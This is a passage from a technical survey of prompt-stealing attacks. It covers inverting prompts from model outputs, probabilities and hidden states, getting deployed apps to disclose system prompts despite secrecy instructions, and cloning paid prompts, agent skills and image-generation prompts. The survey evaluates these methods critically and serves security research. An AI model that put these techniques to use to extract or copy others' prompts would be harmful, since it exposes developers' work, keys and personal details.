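The main target was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. One round of step 1 produces roughly 38 million tokens, which takes about an hour on one A100 graphics card. The attacker can repeat step 4 to get several candidate prompts, but the method offers no sure way to pick out the original.

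The claim of "near-exact" reconstruction rests mainly on an "exact match" score of 64.77 on 100 ShareGPT prompts, compared with 25.44 for the best of three versions of output2prompt. The other scores are inconsistent with PTP having recovered about 65 of the 100 prompts word for word, which is how a reader would naturally interpret the 64.77.

One of these is token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens that the method recovered. An identical prompt has a token F1 of 100, so the average can't be lower than the percentage of identical prompts. Here the average is 63.64, slightly below the supposed exact-match rate. Suhail and colleagues also plot exact match as a range of values, although under the strict definition each prompt can only score 0 or 100.

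The 64.77 therefore seems to measure how closely the tokens match on average. "Near-exact" fairly describes many individual results, since the plots show a large group of prompts with nearly perfect scores, but it is unclear how many prompts were identical. In one example, the target prompt asked for steps to create a Pinterest advertising campaign for a named brand. PTP returned that request word for word but added a question about making the campaign effective, which was not in the target prompt.

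The results for other models are weaker. The exact-match score was 17 on replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, with an inverter that used Qwen's architecture and tokens. Suhail and colleagues attribute much of the drop to differences in how the two models divide text into tokens, and acknowledge that near-exact recovery requires the target model's tokenizer. The small Qwen model may also be an unusually easy target. In one of their examples, its reply to a question about competitors' pricing starts by repeating most of the question. A reply that didn't restate the question would give PTP less information about the prompt.

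### Using next-token probabilities

Morris and Zhao replaced one word with a synonym near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia texts and measured how the model's next-token probabilities changed. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a measure of difference in which likely tokens count most, fell towards zero when the replaced word was far back in the text. But the probabilities still differed when compared bit by bit. Much of the information about earlier words was in the probabilities of tokens that the model would hardly ever choose.

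Their inverter takes the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token, which for Llama 2 is a list of 32,000 numbers. It takes their logarithms, cuts the list into 42 pieces and converts each piece into a vector that T5 can process as if it were a word. T5 then writes the prompt. After training on more than two million prompts, the inverter recovered 26.6 percent of new prompts exactly for the base version of Llama 2 7B and 23.4 percent for the chat version. An inverter that Morris and Zhao trained on single sampled replies from the chat version recovered none exactly.

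The mistakes often involved names. A question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* was recovered as one about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. The recovered question had the same structure as the original, but every identifying detail was wrong.

If a provider doesn't return the whole list, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct it. Some services let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the score of a chosen token. Suppose the model's top choice is "Paris" and the attacker wants to know how far behind "Lyon" is. If adding 4 to the score of "Lyon" doesn't make it the top choice but adding 8 does, the gap is between 4 and 8, and each further query halves that range. Measuring all 32,000 tokens to 16 bits of precision would take about 512,000 queries for a single prompt.

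Nazir and colleagues found in 2025 that most of those measurements are redundant. A language model computes a final hidden state h, which is a list of D numbers, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get one score for each token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For any token i and a reference token r,

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and wᵢ is its row in the matrix. Softmax divides all the probabilities by the same total, which cancels out in the subtraction. Each difference therefore gives one linear equation about h. D independent differences capture everything in h, and the remaining probabilities add nothing.

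For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older method needs 100,277 probabilities for each position in the text, while the newer one needs about 4,600. An attacker can therefore cover 21 positions with fewer probabilities than the older method needs for one. Extra positions help because some parts of a prompt only affect the output later in a reply. For instance, an instruction to finish with a joke may have little effect on the first word.

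The method, PILS, feeds the compressed probabilities from many positions into a T5 inverter. On Llama 2 7B Chat, it recovered 24.3 percent of prompts exactly using one position and 51.1 percent using 64. It recovered 60.5 percent of a separate set of prompts asking for code, but only 13.0 percent of a set drawn from conversations about helpful and harmful requests.

With the same number of positions, PILS recovered 45.4 percent of general prompts from Llama 2 Chat but only 32.6 percent from the newer Llama 3 Instruct. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more extensive safety and instruction-following training makes inversion harder, but they call these results preliminary.

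### Why hidden states reveal the prompt and sampled text may not

Hidden states reveal even more than probabilities. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states. Their proof uses the fact that, for any two prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which is a kind of smooth function. Such a function is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set so small that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of landing in it. Some choice of weights always gives the two prompts different hidden states, which rules out the first possibility. The proof also shows that ordinary training steps don't move the weights into that set.

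The same paper turns the theorem into a recovery algorithm called SipIt. A standard language model works from left to right, so the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "a", "b" and "c", and the prompt is "a b". The attacker runs each token through the model and finds that only "a" produces the observed state at the first position. They then try "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" produces the observed state at the second position.

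SipIt keeps the search short by working one position at a time. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, it needs at most a million checks, out of 50,000²⁰ possible prompts. But the attacker must have the model's weights and the hidden state at every position for at least one layer. An attacker could get this access if a service leaked its stored internal values, or if several companies ran different layers of one model. By the theorem, the final position's state is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

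None of this guarantees anything about sampled text, because sampling discards most of the information in the probabilities. Suppose one prompt gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 as the next word, and another gives it 0.96. Anyone who sees the exact probabilities can tell the prompts apart immediately, but the word "Paris" is almost equally likely under both. If the prompts are equally likely at the start and one-word replies are the only evidence, it takes about 2,000 replies on average before the evidence favours the right prompt by 20 to 1.

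Longer replies help, since every word adds some evidence. But sampling rarely picks unlikely tokens, so the information that Morris and Zhao found in them is mostly lost. Raising the temperature setting makes these tokens more common, which recovers a little of that information. Output2prompt used a temperature of 1.5, and its BLEU score fell from 56.9 to 45.0 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the most likely token, so repeating a query normally gives the same reply and no new evidence.

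### Getting a service to disclose its prompt

All of these methods infer a prompt from its effects. In disclosure, an attacker instead gets the model to copy its system prompt into a reply, which is possible because the prompt is part of the model's input. The attacker then has the actual words, which can include instructions that ordinary replies never reflect, such as the one about "CHANGE". Disclosure avoids the limits on inference from ordinary replies, but its success depends on whether the model complies with the request and whether the service blocks the answer.

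Disclosure also requires the attacker to send their own messages to the service, so it doesn't help an investigator who has only a published text. It doesn't work on an app that accepts only a fixed list of questions, and the service's owner may find the attacker's requests suspicious.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how often attacks recover a hidden prompt, using prompts they already knew. They hid 853 test prompts in each of 11 models and requested them in up to 105 different ways. They counted an exact match if every sentence of the hidden prompt appeared somewhere in the attacker's final guess, and an approximate match if at least 90 percent of its tokens appeared in the right order. An attack on one prompt cost less than $1 with GPT-4.

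The researchers recovered most of the prompts from every model. The average rate of approximate matches ranged from 67.9 percent for Alpaca 7B to 95.2 percent for Llama 2 70B Chat. For GPT-4, the approximate match rate was 86.0 percent and the exact match rate was 63.3 percent. These models are old, but the experiment is still useful because the researchers could check each result against the real prompt.

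A model may also invent a plausible prompt instead of revealing the real one. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to compare the answers to different requests, because invented prompts are less likely to agree with one another. When the classifier was at least 90 percent confident in a recovered prompt, the prompt was usually right. They also ran the recovered prompt on six candidate models and checked which model's replies were most similar to the app's. This identified the underlying model correctly for 71.7 percent of 60 test apps. Many inverters require an attacker to have this information.

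Morris and Zhao got no exact matches from direct requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, while Zhang and colleagues report a 44.6 percent success rate for the same model. The difference is partly due to scoring. A reply that starts with a polite phrase and then gives the full prompt contains every sentence of the prompt but isn't an exact match. Morris and Zhao also told the model not to reveal its prompt, and they scored about 20 requests individually, whereas Zhang and colleagues could choose the most promising answer from about 100.

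The best evidence on current products comes from Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*. They tested 200 apps on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. Of the 1,200 apps, 1,064 (89 percent) disclosed their system prompts, with the share ranging from 81.0 to 93.5 percent by platform.

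The team didn't have the original prompts, so they asked developers to confirm the results where possible. In other cases they repeated a request ten times and checked whether at least seven of the answers had consistent content. Two researchers then had to agree that the app had disclosed its prompt. This should exclude most invented prompts, but it can't show that a prompt was complete or correct in every word. The 89 percent therefore measures how many apps disclose something substantial, and isn't comparable with the exact-match rates for inverters.

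Telling the model to keep its instructions secret offers little protection. About 52 percent of the apps that disclosed their prompts, or roughly 553 apps, had such an instruction. Even if all 136 apps that disclosed nothing had one too, the instruction would have failed in 553 of 689 apps, or 80 percent.

All the disclosed prompts described how the app worked in enough detail to help someone copy it. Yang and colleagues also found developers' personal details, such as phone numbers and home addresses, in 2.9 percent of them, and access secrets in 1.6 percent. One popular travel app had the key for a paid mapping service in its system prompt, so anyone who obtained the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. Alibaba and Baidu classified the disclosures as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

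### Access and results compared

The table gives the best result for each method. The tests used different prompts, models and definitions of a match, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Outputs per prompt | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and Zhang | A reply and the model's name | 1 | Cosine similarity of 0.832, for direct prompts |
| output2prompt | Replies, and an inverter trained on similar ones | 64 | 41.0% exact for a base model, 21.1% for a chat model |
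| Inv2A | Replies and the target model's weights | 1 for user prompts, 8 for system prompts | 10.43% exact for user prompts, 0.40% for system prompts |
| PTP | A reply, queries to the target model for training, and its tokenizer | 1 | Token-match score of 64.77, which isn't a share of identical prompts |
| Inversion by Morris and Zhao | All next-token probabilities at one position | 1 list | 26.6% exact |
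| PILS | Some next-token probabilities at many positions | 64 positions in one reply | 51.1% exact for general prompts, 60.5% for code prompts |
| SipIt | The model's weights and the hidden states at every position | 1 set of states | Exact recovery, almost surely |
| Disclosure tests by Zhang and colleagues | Permission to send messages | Up to 105 | 95.2% approximate for Llama 2 70B Chat |
| Disclosure by live apps, from Yang and colleagues | Permission to send messages | 10 for each request | 89% of 1,200 apps disclosed a system prompt |

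## Copying what a text prompt does

Copying what a prompt does is easier than recovering the prompt itself in that the copy doesn't have to match the original wording. But the copy also has to work on new inputs, and a marketplace listing usually shows only one input with its output.

### How PRSA builds a copy

Yang and colleagues designed PRSA for this situation. They first show that simply asking a language model to guess the prompt can fail. Their example target prompt asks for advertising copy with colloquial language, an attractive title, emoji and tags. GPT-3.5's guess left out most of these instructions and named the sample input, a "Mobile Phone". GPT-4 wrote a longer guess with the same two faults, and telling the models to avoid details of the sample input didn't solve the problem.

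PRSA deals with the missing instructions by learning from prompts that the attacker already has. When Yang and colleagues had a model guess about 500 public prompts, its mistakes were similar within each category. For emails, the guesses often neglected the topic, style and logical structure. The method has five steps:

1. The attacker collects about 50 public prompts from the target prompt's category, with an input and an output for each.
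2. A language model guesses each prompt from its input and output. The attacker runs the guess on the same input to get a new output.
3. A model compares the new output with the original on features such as tone, structure and audience, and scores each feature out of 10. Features that score below 9 go on a list. The attacker then repeats steps 2 and 3, telling the model to pay attention to the listed features.
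4. For the target prompt, the model describes each listed feature of the sample output in a sentence, and writes a prompt from these descriptions.
5. The attacker looks for words in this prompt that are close in meaning to nouns in the sample input. They replace some of these words with blanks, starting with the closest, and test several versions. The version whose output is most similar to the sample output becomes the recovered prompt.

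The first three steps don't involve the target prompt, so an attacker can do them once for a whole category. The fifth step, pruning, tests several versions because removing too many words would also remove real instructions.

Both parts of the method, the feature list and pruning, improve the recovered prompts. In Yang and colleagues' test on six categories, the recovered prompts' outputs had a semantic similarity to the target outputs of 0.59 with neither part, 0.68 with the feature list alone, 0.71 with pruning alone and 0.80 with both.

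### Tests on paid prompts and GPTs

Yang and colleagues bought 360 prompts from PromptBase, 20 in each of 18 categories. Half were for GPT-3.5 and half for GPT-4. They tested each recovered prompt on two inputs and generated three outputs for each. The target prompt itself produces different text each time, so they divided the similarity between the recovered prompt's outputs and the target's outputs by the similarity among the target's own outputs.

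A copy counted as successful if it scored at least 0.75 for meaning (measured with embeddings), 0.75 for syntax (measured by comparing sentence structures), and 0.9 for the overall structure of the text. The researchers also attacked 100 popular apps from OpenAI's GPT Store, all said to have instructions protecting their prompts. The table shows the share of successful copies.

| Method | PromptBase, GPT-3.5 | PromptBase, GPT-4 | GPT Store apps |
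|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO, a general method for improving prompts | 4.4% | 17.2% | 16% |
| Sha and Zhang's attack | 6.7% | 17.8% | 14% |
| output2prompt | 8.3% | 8.9% | 39% |
| PLEAK, a disclosure attack | not applicable | not applicable | 31% |
| PRSA | 31.7% | 46.1% | 52% |

The paper's headline success rate of 46.1 percent for marketplaces covers only the GPT-4 prompts. Across all 360 prompts, PRSA succeeded on about 140, or 39 percent. The rate probably depends heavily on the thresholds, because the average semantic score for the GPT-3.5 prompts was 0.76, just above the required 0.75. The test also used only two inputs per prompt, which is few when customers might use a prompt on hundreds.

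Tone was easier to copy than content. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the copied prompts' outputs from 1 to 10. For the GPT-3.5 prompts, PRSA scored 9.18 for tone and 7.04 for accuracy, while Sha and Zhang's attack scored 6.94 for tone and 3.64 for accuracy. Twenty people who compared outputs for 50 prompts also rated PRSA highest. They complained that the other methods' copies often included material from the sample input, which led to irrelevant answers on new inputs.

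Each successful copy cost the researchers only 1.3 to 2.1 percent of the average price of a GPT-3.5 prompt, or 11.6 to 12.3 percent for GPT-4. These figures include the cost of failed attempts, but they apply only if someone knows which attempts failed. A thief without the original prompt can't easily tell, and more than half of their copies would fail.

An attacker copying a GPT Store app can choose the inputs and also ask the app to describe itself. While copying Math, an app with over a million conversations, the researchers discovered a hidden feature that starts a story told in ASCII art when a user enters 4 in calculator mode. Ordinary replies would be unlikely to reveal this, so the researchers may have learned of it from the app's description of itself. The developers of Math and of a travel planner with over 10,000 conversations confirmed the prompts recovered from their apps.

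PRSA can fail when the output mostly reflects the user's input, as in simple question answering. An app that only answers factual questions may behave much like the bare model, so an attacker can infer little about its prompt from its replies.

### Prompts written by real users

Tan and colleagues suspected that researchers had been testing attacks on prompts that were too easy. In three datasets that earlier studies used, the average prompt had 14 words (Alpaca), 23 words (Self-Instruct) and 7 words (Arxiv Math). The average was 77 words in a collection of 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites.

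The team removed jailbreaks, templates with gaps for the user's input, prompts of fewer than five words and prompts longer than their outputs. They then sampled 421 of the remaining 1,855 prompts and used GPT-3.5 Turbo both to generate the target outputs and to carry out the attacks. Leaving out prompts longer than their outputs probably helped the attacker. Without templates, the study didn't test whether a copy works on new inputs, the problem PRSA's pruning addresses. Functionality in this study means how well a recovered prompt reproduces a single output.

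One of the attacks they tested was DORY, by Gao, Peng and colleagues (2024), who found that language models tend to be more certain of the words in a reply that also appear in the prompt. A token's uncertainty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has an uncertainty of 2.30. Across three models, tokens that also appeared in the prompt had an average uncertainty 40 to 61 percent lower than other tokens.

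DORY uses this pattern to improve a first guess:

1. A model drafts a prompt from the target output, after seeing a few examples of outputs and their prompts.
2. It picks out a key sentence from the target output. The tokens in that sentence with below-average uncertainty become hints about the target prompt.
3. The attacker runs the draft and extracts hints from its output in the same way. Hints that appear only for the draft count as noise.
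4. The model writes the final prompt from the target output, the draft, the hints and the noise.

Suppose the target output gives the hints "lighthouse", "keeper" and "storm", while the draft's output gives "lighthouse", "storm" and "ship". "Ship" is then the noise, which suggests that the draft led the model to include something that wasn't in the target prompt.

On Alpaca prompts with GPT-3.5, DORY had a BLEU score of 0.244, compared with 0.150 for a model that only saw examples. Its METEOR score was barely higher, at 0.222 compared with 0.220. Tan and colleagues measured a BLEU score of 0.026 for DORY on the prompts from real users. They also had to give it the token probabilities, which people rarely post with an output.

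### How T-GPS revises a prompt

Tan and colleagues then built their own attack, T-GPS, which improves a draft prompt by repeatedly testing it. A model drafts a prompt from the target output, and the attacker runs it. The model compares the result with the target output and writes several criticisms of the draft, for example that it doesn't mention a mix of experienced and young players. It then rewrites the draft in response to each criticism. The attacker runs the new versions, keeps the four whose outputs are most similar to the target output, and repeats the process. Attackers can use a similar loop to replicate images.

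The criticisms are called text gradients, after the gradients a training algorithm uses to adjust a model's weights. Six rounds took about 250 requests and cost about $0.30 per prompt. A shorter search with two rounds and two surviving drafts cost about a sixth as much and still beat the earlier methods on a second dataset.

The table gives the scores on prompts from real users. The single request asks a model what prompt would produce the output, and it is the starting point of Sha and Zhang's attack.

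| Attack | METEOR, prompts | METEOR, outputs | BLEU, prompts | BLEU, outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 0.157 | 0.310 | 0.023 | 0.076 |
| DORY | 0.184 | 0.318 | 0.026 | 0.083 |
| PRSA | 0.207 | 0.323 | 0.035 | 0.086 |
| T-GPS with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.253 | 0.440 | 0.034 | 0.179 |
| T-GPS with GPT-4 Turbo | 0.260 | 0.586 | 0.024 | 0.347 |

PRSA was scored only on the 259 prompts that fitted into one of six categories, so its test wasn't quite the same. These categories were also much more varied than PromptBase's. For a prompt about a confession to a priest, PRSA's list of features included local LGBTQ laws and company achievements, left over from other prompts. Its low scores are therefore consistent with its better results on marketplace prompts.

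### Better outputs without better prompts

T-GPS improved on PRSA's METEOR score by 0.117 for outputs but only 0.046 for prompts. Switching the attacker's model to GPT-4 Turbo added another 0.146 for outputs but only 0.007 for prompts, and the BLEU score for prompts fell from 0.034 to 0.024. The stronger model found prompts that reproduced the output better but were no closer to the original wording.

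This happens because T-GPS scores drafts only by their outputs, so copying a detail from the target output into a draft usually raises its score, even if the target prompt didn't contain that detail. In one case, the target prompt asked for a description of an innovative university course on any topic. GPT-3.5 invented a course called "Future of Work: Navigating the Digital Landscape", and T-GPS produced a prompt that asked for that course.

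The recovered prompt is a poor functional copy too, despite its similar output. If run again, the original prompt may well produce a course on another topic, while the recovered prompt would still specify the same one. A high score for matching one output can therefore mean that the attacker has stored that output in the prompt without copying what the target prompt does.

In two of the team's examples, the output score was a poor guide to how well the prompt had been recovered. The best-recovered prompt asked for a business plan for a freelancing platform and listed the sections it should contain. Its METEOR score was 0.833 for the prompt but only 0.432 for the output. In one of the worst recoveries, the target prompt was "You help and buld a Perfect story", and T-GPS produced a detailed request for a legend about a kind girl named Lily in a village between hills and forests. This recovery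 scored 0.046 for the prompt but 0.619 for the output, so an attacker who could see only the output scores would trust the wrong result.

### How specific was the original prompt?

Tan and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is judging how abstract the target prompt was. A general request and a very detailed one can lead to the same output, and the attacker doesn't know which details the user asked for and which the model added.

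In their priest example, both methods recovered prompts that were too general. The target prompt tells the model to act as a Catholic priest during confession, ask about the user's sins, give moral guidance and advise on how to atone. It also tells the model to be respectful and to ignore the fact that it isn't a qualified spiritual adviser. The single request recovered an instruction to write a script of a confession, which would produce a finished dialogue instead of a conversation with the user. DORY picked out hints such as "a", "with" and "heart", and recovered a request for a compassionate message.

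T-GPS recovered much more, including the Catholic teachings, the user's sins and the advice on making amends. But its prompt also included instructions to remind the parishioner of God's infinite mercy and to recommend prayer and reflection, which the target prompt doesn't mention. These came from the model's reply, and they would seem natural as instructions.

The formula for prompt recovery shows why scoring outputs favors overly detailed prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 1,000 asks only for a story, and one in 10 million asks for a story about a kind girl named Lily in a village between hills and forests. The model writes such a story 1 percent of the time for the first request and 90 percent of the time for the second. The detailed prompt is 90 times as likely to produce the story, but the simple one is 10,000 times as common, so the simple prompt is about 110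 times as likely to be the original. T-GPS doesn't factor in how common a prompt is, so it would choose the detailed one.

Longer prompts reduce the problem when their instructions are visible in the output. If a user asks for sections on pricing and scalability, the output will normally have them, and an attacker is right to copy them. This fits the results for T-GPS, which did better relative to earlier methods as the target prompts got longer. A carefully specified prompt, often the kind worth selling, can therefore be easier to steal than a vague one.

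Several outputs from the same prompt would also help. If three runs give three different courses, the prompt probably didn't name a course. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) uses a few outputs and a search inspired by genetic algorithms. Li and Klabjan report that their recovered prompts are closer to the originals in meaning and function than those of earlier methods. But Suhail and colleagues conclude from their tests of PTP that simply prompting a capable model isn't enough for exact recovery.

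### Choosing the tasks: tests on 2026 models

PRSA and T-GPS targeted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from attacks on agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions, often with reference data and scripts, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. Some companies sell the output of a skill while keeping the skill itself hidden. A customer can choose and send many tasks, which gives them far more evidence about the skill than a single sample would.

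Hua, Xu and Li (2026), in *Behavioral Skill Reconstruction*, use this access to write a program that imitates the skill. Their attack, SkillClone, compares the program's answers with the service's and corrects the program where they disagree. For example, suppose a skill gives certain documents higher priority if they have more than 500 words. If the program uses "500 or more" instead, only a document with exactly 500 words will reveal the mistake.

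The tests of SkillClone covered 21 skills from public collections, with up to 162 queries for each. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model behind the service, the programs gave the correct answer for 75 percent of new inputs on average. Programs written from the skills' public descriptions alone did so for 25 percent. One skill contained a list of ten preferred stars for navigation. Without queries, the attacker's model guessed the brightest stars and got every rank wrong, but after querying the service it got all ten right.

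When tested with GPT-5.6 Luna running as a full agent, SkillClone beat a trivial baseline on 19 of the 21 skills, with an average accuracy of 82 percent. Its successful copies shared only 35 to 59 percent of their tokens with the original skills, so the gap between fidelity and functionality appears here too. However, these skills have a single correct answer for each input, which makes mistakes much easier to find than in advertising copy or stories.

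An attacker also can't test for rules they haven't thought of. On a skill for the strategy game Civilization VI, accuracy stayed near 60 percent because the attacker's model never tested for the bonus that certain districts get from a neighbouring Government Plaza. When Hua and colleagues supplied this factor, accuracy reached 100 percent.

In *Daydreaming*, Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026) choose every task to distinguish between competing guesses about a skill. If a skill might sort security alerts by severity or by time, the attacker sends a minor alert followed by a serious one, and the order of the results shows which guess is right. They copied seven skills from services running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, using about 32 tasks for each skill. When they replaced these tasks with ordinary ones in one stage of the attack on Opus 5, the copies' score on the checks within each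 test task fell from 0.764 to 0.626. An agent without any skill scored 0.566.

The headline result is that the copies recovered 86.8 percent of the benefit of the original skills for Kimi K3. They recovered 71.6 percent for Opus 5 and 35.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are based on how many checks the agent passed, including in tasks it didn't complete. Counting only completed tasks, the copies recovered 72.7, 27.3 and 18.2 percent, respectively. The results are noisy because there were only five test tasks. On one of them, a software audit, the Kimi K3 copy succeeded in 71 percent of runs and the original skills in 14 percent.

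On a network intrusion task, the original skills succeeded every time and none of the copies did. The copies probably lacked the exact cutoffs for suspicious traffic, judging by Hua and colleagues' results. Their copy of an intrusion-detection skill was 50 percent accurate, no better than a trivial baseline, because the general-purpose queries used to make it missed those cutoffs. Hand-designed queries that tested values around the cutoffs raised its accuracy to between 96 and 100 percent.

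Some services also show customers which tools the agent used and what those tools returned. When Tsai and colleagues could see this record for Opus 5, the recovered benefit rose from 71.6 to 87.0 percent. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) describes SigLeak, an attack that relies on such records to infer a skill's behaviour even when the agent refuses to disclose its instructions.

The Opus 5 copies were useful despite containing very little of the original material. Only one of the 104 numerical constants in the original skills appeared exactly in the copies. Tsai and colleagues also prove that no series of tasks can guarantee recovery of the exact files, because a skill may include text that never affects the agent's behaviour, such as an unused note.

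## Reading a prompt off an image

A text reply often repeats words from its prompt, but an image usually contains none of them, so recovering the prompt means translating pixels back into words. The quickest methods do this from the image alone. Generating no test images saves computation, but it also means these methods can't check whether the recovered prompt produces anything like the target image.

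### Why a caption isn't enough

The simplest approach is to use a captioning model, which describes a picture in a sentence. Shen and colleagues tried this with BLIP, an open model from Salesforce. One of their target prompts asks for "a full portrait of a beautiful post apocalyptic Bedouin explorer", followed by nine modifiers, such as "digital painting" and "sharp focus", and the names of three artists. BLIP's caption was "a woman in a costume with a gun", which describes the subject only generally and leaves out the style.

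BLIP's training captions help explain this. The version tested was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs of ordinary scenes. According to *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), the people who wrote the captions were told not to give people proper names. A model trained on such captions tends to call a celebrity "a woman", whereas someone writing an image prompt would use the celebrity's name. The photographs also show the real world, so the model learns little about naming art styles.

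BLIP's captions had an average text similarity of 0.19 to the target prompts, measured as the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. The captions contained almost none of the prompts' modifiers. People who compared the images generated from these captions with the target images gave them 1.65 out of 5.

### Adding phrases with CLIP Interrogator

CLIP Interrogator starts with a BLIP caption and adds phrases for the style. pharmapsychotic, in *clip-interrogator*, the tool's page on the hosting site Replicate, offers it as a way to make more images similar to a given one. Its purpose is therefore image replication, although researchers often use it as a baseline for prompt recovery. The tool's code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, has four steps:

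1. BLIP writes a caption of up to 20 tokens.
2. CLIP compares the picture with lists of media, artists, art websites and art movements. The tool takes the best phrase from each list.
3. The tool tries all 16 combinations of these four phrases after the caption, including none of them, and keeps the prompt that CLIP rates as most similar to the picture.
4. It then tries adding each of up to 2,048 other phrases and keeps the one that gives the highest similarity. It repeats this up to 25 times, but stops as soon as no phrase improves the score.

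The fourth step is a greedy search, which adds whichever phrase raises the score most and never removes one it has already added. Suppose the current prompt scores 0.20, adding "watercolor" raises this to 0.23, and adding "soft light" raises it to 0.22 (these numbers are invented). The tool keeps "watercolor". If adding "soft light" and "pastel sketch" instead would have scored 0.26, the tool may never find that prompt, because it can't remove "watercolor". Trying every combination of phrases would avoid this problem but take far too long.

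CLIP Interrogator's main problem is that it scores phrases by how well they fit the picture, with no Bayesian prior for how likely someone was to write them. A better search wouldn't fix this. For the portrait of the explorer, the tool added "looks like alison brie", and three of the four resulting pictures looked more like that actress.

Shen and colleagues also tested the tool with a longer phrase list. Expanding the list from about 7,600 phrases to 77,616 raised image similarity from 0.75 to 0.77 but lowered modifier overlap from 0.02 to 0.01. The extra phrases gave the tool more ways to match the picture but didn't help it recover the original words.

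*PROMPTMINER* (2025) describes a newer method, VGD, in which CLIP guides a large language model as it writes a readable prompt. VGD needs no extra training, so it doesn't learn from examples how people write image prompts.

### The habits of people who write image prompts

To study those habits, Shen and colleagues collected prompts from Lexica, an online gallery of Stable Diffusion images. They searched it with 5,000 known prompts and retrieved the 50 most similar prompts for each, along with their images. After removing duplicates and unusable results, they had 61,467 prompt-image pairs.

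The average prompt was 237 characters long, and the subject took up only 56 of them. The rest was mostly modifiers, about 11 per prompt. A caption that matched the subject perfectly would therefore still miss about three quarters of the text.

People used 77,616 different modifiers, but only 7,672 of them appeared more than ten times and 1,109 more than 100 times. This helps an attacker because a fairly short list covers most of what people write. The 7,672 modifiers are 9.88 percent of the total. Deng and colleagues mistakenly give that figure as the share of modifiers that Shen and colleagues' attack recovers.

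Artists' names made up about 14 percent of the modifiers in a prompt, and art websites another 6 percent. Three quarters were miscellaneous phrases such as "highly detailed" and "8k". Greg Rutkowski, the most popular artist, was mentioned 11,552 times.

These habits are so strong that an attacker could score fairly well without looking at the picture. The five most common modifiers are "artstation", "highly detailed", "concept art", "8k" and "sharp focus". An attacker who always guessed these five would get about 2.3 of them right on average. With 11 modifiers in the target prompt, the overlap would be roughly 2.3 / (11 + 5 − 2.3), or 0.17. This is only an estimate from averages, but it is far above CLIP Interrogator's 0.01. The overlap score therefore partly measures how well an attack exploits people's habits, as well as how much it recovers from the image.

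### How PromptStealer works

PromptStealer (Shen et al., USENIX Security 2024) learns these habits from examples. It was an early attack designed specifically for image prompts, and later researchers regularly compare their methods with it. It handles the two parts of a prompt separately.

A captioning model writes the subject of the prompt. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the COCO-trained version of BLIP on Lexica images paired with their subjects. This teaches it to write the more specific descriptions that people use in prompts and to recognise subjects in paintings and digital art.

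PromptStealer finds the modifiers with a multi-label classifier, which can assign any number of labels to an image. The classifier gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of the 7,672 modifiers that appear more than ten times in the collection, such as "artstation", "sharp focus" and "oil painting". PromptStealer keeps the modifiers that score above 0.6 and puts them after the subject.

For the explorer, PromptStealer generated "a full portrait of a post apocalyptic offworld adventurer". It also recovered all nine style modifiers and all three artists' names.

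### Results on Lexica and elsewhere

Shen and colleagues trained PromptStealer on 80 percent of the Lexica pairs and tested it on the rest. They also trained an ordinary captioner on the same data as a baseline.

| Method | Human rating (1 to 5) | Modifier overlap | Text similarity | Image similarity | Pixel similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP caption | 1.65 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
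| BLIP trained on Lexica | 3.20 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 2.95 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| PromptStealer | 4.45 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The human ratings cover only ten target images, each rated by two people. A score of 3 means similar content in quite a different style, and a 4 means a similar picture with some differences in detail. CLIP Interrogator averaged 2.95, which is consistent with it starting from a reasonable caption and then adding the wrong style.

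Pixel similarity is almost useless here. It measures the average difference in value between pixels at the same position, so it penalises a castle that has moved slightly to the left even if a viewer would hardly notice. All four methods scored 0.89 or 0.90. In a separate test on ten images, a prompt-writing app based on GPT-4 scored 0.91, higher than PromptStealer, although its modifier overlap was 0.00 and people rated its pictures at 3.2. The test used an old model and very few images, so it is better evidence about the measure than about what current chatbots can do.

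The overlap of 0.43 may be too optimistic. Lexica returned prompts in groups of 50 similar ones, and Shen and colleagues note that similar prompts probably came from the same user refining an idea. Unless they put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, PromptStealer trained on prompts very similar to many of the test prompts. The explorer's three artists are a likely example, because PromptStealer returned their names as a single phrase, which it could only do if that exact combination appeared more than ten times in the collection.

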